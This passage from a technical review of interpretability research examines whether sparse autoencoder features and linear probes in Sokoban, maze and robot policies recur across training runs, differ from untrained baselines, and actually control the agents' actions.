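If p is the probability that t reaches the threshold, a latent has at least one chance match among m random vectors with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m:

| Dimensions | Threshold | Chance match among 512 latents | Chance match among 2,048 latents |
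|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.7 | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 54% | 96% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 36% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table assumes that directions are spread evenly over all the dimensions. Under that assumption, chance matches at a threshold of 0.7 are negligible for a single Sokoban square, which has 32 numbers per layer. But if the 32 channels vary mostly along eight directions, the features in both dictionaries will concentrate in those eight dimensions, and the last row applies. Before matching dictionaries for a small policy, it is therefore worth checking how many dimensions the activations fill.

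*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) also measures chance matches directly, by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries. The rotation preserves the angles between that dictionary's features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. In the paper's 512-dimensional layer, no pair reached 0.7 after the rotation. This test could be too lenient in a small layer, because the rotation also moves the dictionary out of the few dimensions that the activations fill. Rotating only within those dimensions would give a fairer chance level.

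None of this works for two separately trained policies, because their coordinates have no common meaning. A researcher would have to feed both networks the same recorded episodes and correlate how strongly their latents activate. Lim and colleagues used such correlations as a second check on their matches within one network. For latents that recurred across seeds, the median correlation with the matched latent was 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03.

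### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. The two shared only 42% of their latents, compared with 30% on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears across runs. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. They then removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction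 and the language model's predictions far more.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried to make latents more repeatable by adding a penalty on the autoencoder's squared weights. The table puts their result beside the others. All the autoencoders in it use a TopK rule:

| Study | Language model | Latents | What counts as recurring | Share |
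|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Strict match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Match in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Strict match across three runs | under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384, about 90% of them dead | Strict match across three runs, live latents only | about 35% |

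The two Pythia-70M studies used the same layer but different matching rules. Jedryszek and Crook used the looser, decoder-only rule and still found matches for fewer than 10% of latents without the penalty. Dictionary size, the number of active latents and the training recipe evidently matter a great deal, so there is no typical rate that a policy study could use.

The weight penalty helped less than the percentages suggest, because at one setting it left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. About 35% of 1,699 is roughly 600 shared latents, and 2% of 16,384 is roughly 330, so the number of shared latents may only have doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training an ordinary autoencoder of that size.

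The kind of autoencoder and the number of active latents both affected recurrence in ways relevant to small policies. At a similar sparsity on GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in the L1 autoencoder and 52% in the TopK one, although the TopK one explained more variance (0.892 against 0.833). In the study by Lim and colleagues, on a layer with 512 coordinates, the share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Dead latents explain only part of the drop to 3%, since just 16% of the live ones were stable. The Sokoban autoencoders with 16 active latents for 32 coordinates have the same ratio of one half as the setting with 3% stable latents. Nobody knows whether this ratio explains the drop, but the match is a reason to test whether the Sokoban features recur.

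The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on part of the data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million activations. In one configuration, 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller amounts of data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has stopped changing. A Sokoban policy can quickly supply 50 million single-square activations, but neighbouring squares and steps are so alike that they probably provide much less information than 50 million pieces of text.

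All the seed studies that report their data order kept it fixed across runs. Recurrence would presumably be lower if the data changed along with the seed, for example if a researcher collected new episodes for each autoencoder.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

Training many autoencoders takes compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run. The best one was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred across seeds more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they reasoned that training with any seed would have to recover an isolated direction but could recover different directions in a crowded region. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent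 is active. Six such statistics together reached 0.869.

In the correlation check, matched latents agreed most in the most crowded regions. This is evidence against the possibility that crowded latents match by accident because they have more vectors nearby. Accidental matches are more likely in a layer with few dimensions, so the result may not hold there.

### A stable subspace with unstable axes

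Recurrence can be low even when autoencoders find real structure, because they can divide the same structure differently. Suppose a policy stores its heading as two coordinates. One autoencoder may cover that plane with latents for north, east, south and west, and another with latents for the four diagonals. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grow, but only if every best solution contains the same latents, and a plane like this one can violate that condition.

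Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability in GPT-2 has this form. The directions that best summarise the unstable latents of one run also summarise those of other runs well. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable latents fill about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, modestly fewer than the 620 or so filled by equally large sets of stable latents. Finding that runs share a region this large is a much weaker result than finding that they share a plane.

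They also built an artificial example with 32 dimensions, the same number as one Sokoban square. Of its 100 features, 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many of these unstable latents must point partly out of the plane, because if 20 latents pointed in random directions within it, a latent in the plane from another seed would match at least one of them 99.7% of the time. The autoencoders therefore mixed those features with others as well as dividing them differently.

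Researchers should compare the spaces that groups of latents span before calling a policy feature irreproducible. A linear probe for the heading would work equally well on either set of four latents. Naming individual latents is still a problem, because the "north-east" latent in one run has no counterpart in the other.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues mainly tested whether common quality scores for autoencoders fall when the network is untrained. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version had entirely random weights, scaled like the trained ones, and another kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they replaced each occurrence of a word in the trained model's input with a new random vector, which destroyed the input's structure.

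They scored latents by automatic interpretation. A language model describes each latent from examples, then in a separate call uses that description to judge whether marked words in new text activate the latent. In the larger models, latents from trained and randomised networks got similar scores, and only the control fell to near chance. In the smallest models, latents from the randomised networks scored lower.

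In randomised networks, most latents responded to only one or a few words at every depth, whereas the later layers of trained networks had latents that responded to a wider range of words. An autoencoder on an untrained network may therefore be correctly describing structure that was already in the text and survived the random layers. A clear description of a latent is not evidence that training produced it.

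Recurrence distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than interpretation scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still got high interpretation scores.

The same contrast may not appear in a small policy. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban observation has only seven kinds of square. A random layer that processes each square separately produces at most seven different activations, so an autoencoder with one active latent per square could learn one latent for each kind, whatever the seed, even though the policy is untrained. Recurrence across seeds therefore can't replace the comparison with an untrained policy.

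Features that the network has to compute should disappear when its weights are random. When the chess model described earlier had random weights, autoencoders on it reconstructed almost nothing of the board, because the list of moves doesn't state where the pieces now stand. Heap and colleagues think their results may also differ from the chess results because useful board-game concepts aren't necessarily rare. A Sokoban policy with random weights should likewise have no latent for the direction in which a box will leave its square.

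### Dictionaries that are partly random

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary vectors that never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random vectors and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
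- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training can change only each latent's threshold and the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

These results are for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and an autoencoder with about 74,000 latents, of which 160 are active on average. Probing uses the single best latent for each concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

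| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, with the baselines scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing and 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretation. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes that close on both. The trained autoencoders also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across layers and models. The frozen decoder isn't wholly random, since its vectors were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

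The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, has more freedom than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. In 2,304 dimensions a random r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can point u almost exactly at that feature and give d a cosine of about 0.6 with it. That is far from perfect alignment, but it is also far from a random direction.

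In a layer with 32 coordinates, the constraint would have little effect. Among 512 random vectors, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.51 with it. Moving that vector as far as the constraint allows raises the cosine to about 0.92. A soft-frozen baseline would therefore be nearly the same as a trained autoencoder, and we could learn little from a tie between them. The fully frozen versions are still useful for small policies.

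Even with these reservations, a score that random dictionary vectors can nearly reach is weak evidence that an autoencoder learned the right vectors. One reason is that the best of tens of thousands of latents can score well by chance. Experiments on artificial data also support this conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

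Their training records also suggest that dictionary vectors differ from seed to seed partly because some stay close to their random starting directions. After 5% of training, one autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its dictionary vectors still pointed nearly where they had started.

### Knockoffs against false discoveries

When researchers test many latents against a label, some can seem related to it by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this multiple-testing problem with knockoffs, a statistical method that pairs every latent with a fake one. The fakes have the same averages and correlations as the real latents, but the researcher generates them without using the labels.

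The next step is to fit one logistic regression to the real latents and the fakes together. For latent j, with weight βⱼ and its fake's weight β̃ⱼ, the score is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a latent carries no information about the label beyond what the other latents carry, it is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents with scores below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are there by luck. The researcher chooses the smallest t for which

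(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Then, on average, at most 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries.

Enkhbayar tested whether the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder on Pythia-70M were associated with the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. The method selected 129 of them. Under its selection rule, at most 11 latents can have scored below their fake counterparts by the margin required for selection.

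The guarantee is less reliable than it looks, because the fakes come from a Gaussian distribution, whereas a sparse latent is zero most of the time and never negative. Enkhbayar also treats the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent may also fail because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information.

Knockoffs test whether a latent is associated with a label, which for a policy could be the direction in which a box will next leave a square. A latent could pass this test on an untrained network or appear with only one seed, so selection does not show that it is "real" in the sense of the other tests. The method also treats examples as independent, so a researcher would have to sample widely separated moments, ideally one per episode, instead of using every step.

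## Do the features found control what the policy does?

Researchers have to intervene on a policy's activations to find out whether the policy uses a feature. A latent can recur across seeds and be absent from untrained networks without influencing what the agent does. A quantity that a probe predicts perfectly may also have no influence on the agent's behavior.

### Information that later layers ignore

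If we add a fifth neuron to the miniature network that copies the agent's column, and give it a weight of zero in every action score, a probe for the column will reach an R² of 1. But we could set that neuron to any value without changing any move. Larger networks have plenty of room for information that doesn't affect the action. FAR.AI's Sokoban network ends in 256 neurons that feed four action scores, so the scores depend on at most four activation directions in that layer. Changes in the 252 directions perpendicular to those four can't alter the action, but a probe can still use them.

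*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found something similar in language models, testing 24 families of two-way concepts. The concepts were present in earlier layers, but adding the difference between the two classes' average activations worked only in late layers, where the concept lined up with the model's output step.

A network may also hold the same information twice and use only one copy. In an analysis they describe as speculative, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*) imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous word's activation to the current one. Each concept then has two activation directions, and both may predict the output well although later layers use them differently. The same could happen in a recurrent policy that stores its previous plan beside its current one, because the old plan predicts the next few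 moves almost as well as the new one. A sparse autoencoder would give each copy its own latent but would not show which copy the policy uses.

### The best vector for reading and the best for changing

The weights that best read a feature can differ from the direction the activations move when the feature changes, as in the earlier example with a noisy neuron. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the weights a filter and the direction a pattern, and recommends estimating the pattern as the difference between class averages.

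A probe's weights and the corresponding pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a median cosine similarity between them of 0.30 in one language model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between averages, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

But the difference between averages is not always the better vector for an intervention. Suppose an activation holds two features with equal variance, and we want to raise the first by 1 without changing the second. In one network, their activation directions overlap, at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), but the features vary independently. The best probe for the first feature has weights (1, −0.75), which cancel the second, while the difference between averages points along (1, 0). In another network, the directions are perpendicular,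 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the features have a correlation of 0.6. There the probe points along (1, 0) and the difference between averages along (1, 0.6). Moving far enough to raise the first feature by 1 has these side effects on the second:

| Network | Moving along the probe's weights | Moving along the difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions, independent features | −0.6 | 0 |
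| Perpendicular directions, correlated features | 0 | +0.6 |

The argument for the pattern assumes that the other feature varies independently in the data, as it would in a balanced set of examples. Recorded episodes are seldom balanced. For example, an agent that pushes a box up also moves up, so "the box will go up" and "the agent will go up" tend to occur together.

A probe can also place a large weight on an activation direction that has no effect on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls this dead weight and argues that probes trained without a penalty on their weights are prone to it. It proposes a stricter test than checking whether behaviour changes. If an intervention shifts the represented value by some amount, the output should change by the amount that the true relationship between value and output predicts.

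Adding a vector that detects a concept can have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) added difference-of-means vectors to parts of three language models. Some of these vectors detected a concept very well but consistently suppressed it when added. Torop and colleagues estimated from later activations which vectors were inverted and flipped their signs, which improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Effects can also be much smaller than a probe suggests. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), intervening on selected latents typically had an effect only a few percent as large as the probe's coefficient.

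### Rewriting a probe's answer in Sokoban

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their Sokoban probes by changing the activations just enough to change the probe's answer. If p is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction, they replaced the activation h with

h′ = h + p·max(0, α − h·p)/‖p‖²

The probe's score for that direction is h·p. If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. Otherwise the formula raises it to α with the smallest possible change in the activation. For example, if h·p = 10, α = 30 and ‖p‖² = 50, it adds 0.4p. For the direction probes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of all other classes to zero. Bush and colleagues had added p, which raises the score by the same amount whatever its starting value. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they needed the more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

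The average score in the table is the share of interventions after which the agent acted as the new label specified. The best-case score comes from trying all three alternatives at each moment and counting a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

| Probe | F1 (%) | Average success (%) | Best-case success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
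| Direction of the agent's next move at the square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The agent-direction probe predicts fairly well but has little control over the agent, and its best-case score of 20.7% overstates that control. Three times its average score is 21.3%, almost the same as the best-case score. So if both scores cover the same moments, usually only one of the three directions worked at any moment where the intervention had an effect. This would happen if the intervention pushed the agent to the same second choice whichever direction the researchers asked for. For boxes, the average corresponds to about 1.5 successful directions out of three at such moments, so the probe's vectors do seem to select a particular direction.

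Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some interventions failed because they changed only the square that the box, target or agent currently occupied. The neighbouring squares still held the old plan and contradicted the new one. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Bush and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their own network, with stronger control over the agent's route than over boxes. They built levels with a short route and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and they also added a direction vector at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar length:

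| Layer | Agent route (%) | Random vectors (%) | Box route (%) | Random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because disrupting the short route can be enough to send the agent along the long one. For agent routes, the random vectors' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across only five sets of vectors, so the baseline is imprecise. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

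The rankings may differ because of the levels used. In the agent-route levels, the agent first has to walk to the region that contains all the boxes, so it isn't pushing anything when it chooses its route. In ordinary play, many of its moves are pushes, which the plan for the boxes may determine.

### Path channels

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used single channels of the same FAR.AI network instead of the probes. They sorted all 96 channels by eye. Twenty channels are active on squares that a box will leave in a particular direction, ten do the same for the agent, and 29 mix several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight represent the next action, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

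To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel from five maps of the current board and twelve maps of future movements. The average correlation was 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels, 48% for mixed channels and 40% for the unlabelled channels, which nobody could interpret. Mixed channels make up half of the path channels, and they scored only slightly higher than the unlabelled ones, so this check is weak evidence for their labels.

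They then tested whether the policy depends on the information these channels keep from earlier steps. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation and the channels they had left intact. This erases the channel's stored information but still lets it carry new information. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the gap isn't mainly due to the larger number of path channels.

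A drop in performance shows that the memory matters, but doesn't show that the direction labels are right. For that, Taufeeque and colleagues changed channels according to their labels at 10,000 moments and checked whether they could make the agent take a different action of their choice. They compared the results with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes:

| What they changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
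| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

For the agent, the channels are clearly better than the probe. For boxes, the gain is only 3.8 points, slightly more than the combined error of about 3.3. The two studies also seem to have used levels of different difficulty, so this is weak evidence that the box channels give more control than the probe. The near-perfect scores for next-action channels are the least surprising because they directly feed the stage that chooses the action. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower score for agent channels to moments when the agent is pushing a box and these channels have no influence.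 They did not exclude those moments.

They also claim that the probes had less control because they gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the path. This fits the theory above, and the same paper contains a likely example. The 2024 probes used both the output and the cell state of each layer. Replacing the cell state with its average value at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%, while doing the same to the output left the network unable to solve any level. A probe that spreads its weight over both would therefore direct part of each intervention at numbers that matter less. But the comparison does not isolate this cause, since the two methods also change the activations by different amounts. Repeating the probe interventions with all weights outside the path channels set to zero would test the claim directly. The cell state can still matter in such networks, since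 Bush and colleagues steered theirs by changing only the cell state.

### Interventions on how the plan forms

Since each path channel is a single coordinate, Taufeeque and colleagues could also study the weights that connect them. Some connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Others make channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so only the strongest direction stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one, but when the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

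When a path runs into a wall, the channels become negative there, and the negative values spread back along the path and erase it. The researchers forced these values to be positive at moments from 512 levels and checked whether the neighbouring part of the plan survived. It survived in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for those that represent nearer moves.

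They also tested whether the network chooses routes because they are short. They started it with two unfinished paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each path was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to choose the route that connects first, which in normal play is usually the shortest. These experiments provide stronger evidence than a changed action, because each tests a specific prediction about how the plan will develop.

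To see whether the path channels recur, Taufeeque and colleagues analysed four more networks trained from other seeds. They labelled channels automatically, counting a channel if it predicted a movement with an AUROC above 0.95. This gave 28 to 36 planning channels per network, compared with 38 in the original. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and similar connections for extending paths, and most showed the mutual suppression. The automatic labels only roughly matched the manual ones, with an F1 of 73.7%. In the original network, the automatic method found 31 box channels, compared with 20 found by eye. The replication covers the labels and connections but not the interventions, which were all done on one network.

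### Steering a maze solver

In an earlier example of this approach, from 2023, Mini and colleagues steered their maze-solving network by changing activations in the eleven channels that track the cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner, and in other mazes the policy sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to that corner. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

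To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the policy's typical probability per step of following the direct path to a chosen square. This probability averaged 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Placing real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues also made activation directions by taking the difference in activations between two forward passes (single runs of the network on one input). For their "cheese vector", the two inputs were the same maze with and without the cheese. Only the cheese differs between them, so the vector can't pick up features that merely tend to accompany cheese in the data. Subtracting the vector from the activations in 100 mazes greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese where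 the routes to the cheese and the corner split, but adding it had no effect.

A second vector, made by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was higher, showed the reverse pattern. Adding it drew the agent towards the top-right corner, while subtracting it did nothing. If the policy responded in proportion to each feature's strength, adding and subtracting would have opposite effects. Adding the cheese vector may make no difference because the signal is already strong enough when cheese is visible.

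### A decoded intention that did not redirect the agent

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, extended Bush and colleagues' method to two agents on a 9 × 7 grid with three corridors. Each agent knows only its own goal, and the agents lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Linear probes on one agent's activations predicted which corridor its partner would take. The probes' macro F1 rose from chance level (0.344) at the start to 0.903 by the fifth step.

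The author then added a probe's weight vector to the activations to suggest a different corridor. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. The author suggests that the probe's direction predicts the partner's corridor but is not the direction the policy uses.

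There are simpler explanations. The agent can watch its partner move, so by the fifth step the partner's position may largely reveal its corridor, and a probe on the observations might be just as accurate. The network also receives a new observation at every step, which can overwrite a change made at a single step. If the agent's own goal already determines its corridor, a different belief about its partner should affect only when it enters. The author also points out that both agents share one set of weights, so the decoded intention might reflect the network's knowledge of its own behaviour.

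### Sparse autoencoder latents in robot policies

Researchers intervene on sparse autoencoder latents more often in large robot policies than in small ones, but they also often use the latents in large policies to detect failures. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (October 2026) used latents from the policy OpenVLA to predict whether an episode would fail, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the original activations. Before the robot became unable to recover, the scores were 0.71 for the latents and 0.65 for the activations, with overlapping error ranges. The activations came from the first layer and were averaged over the image, so the predictor may depend mostly on what the camera shows. The study did not intervene on the latents.

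*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, published in November 2026, used sparse features to detect failures and tested whether they control the policy. In simulation, with the policy π0.5, latents detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 0.988 and 6% for the full activations. On a physical robot, the main detectors were not clearly better than chance. An autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA had no latents that matched a concept on the list.

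To test control, the researchers held single latents at a high value throughout simulated episodes. On OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 movement concepts, while random directions had little effect. On π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. For example, activating the latent for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Linear probes for the same decisions also pointed the wrong way, so the problem is not specific to autoencoders. Torop and colleagues found similarly inverted vectors in language models.

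Knowing which latents accompany success doesn't necessarily help a policy succeed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of the robot policy Octo, sampled several candidate action sequences and chose the one that scored highest on latents associated with success. The chosen candidates scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as when candidates were chosen at random or by random latents. The unmodified policy succeeded in all four episodes, and the researchers' own sampling procedure, without this selection, succeeded in three. Four episodes are far too few to measure any harm, because a gap as large as one against three would arise nearly half the time even if selecting by latents made no difference to the sampler's chance of success.
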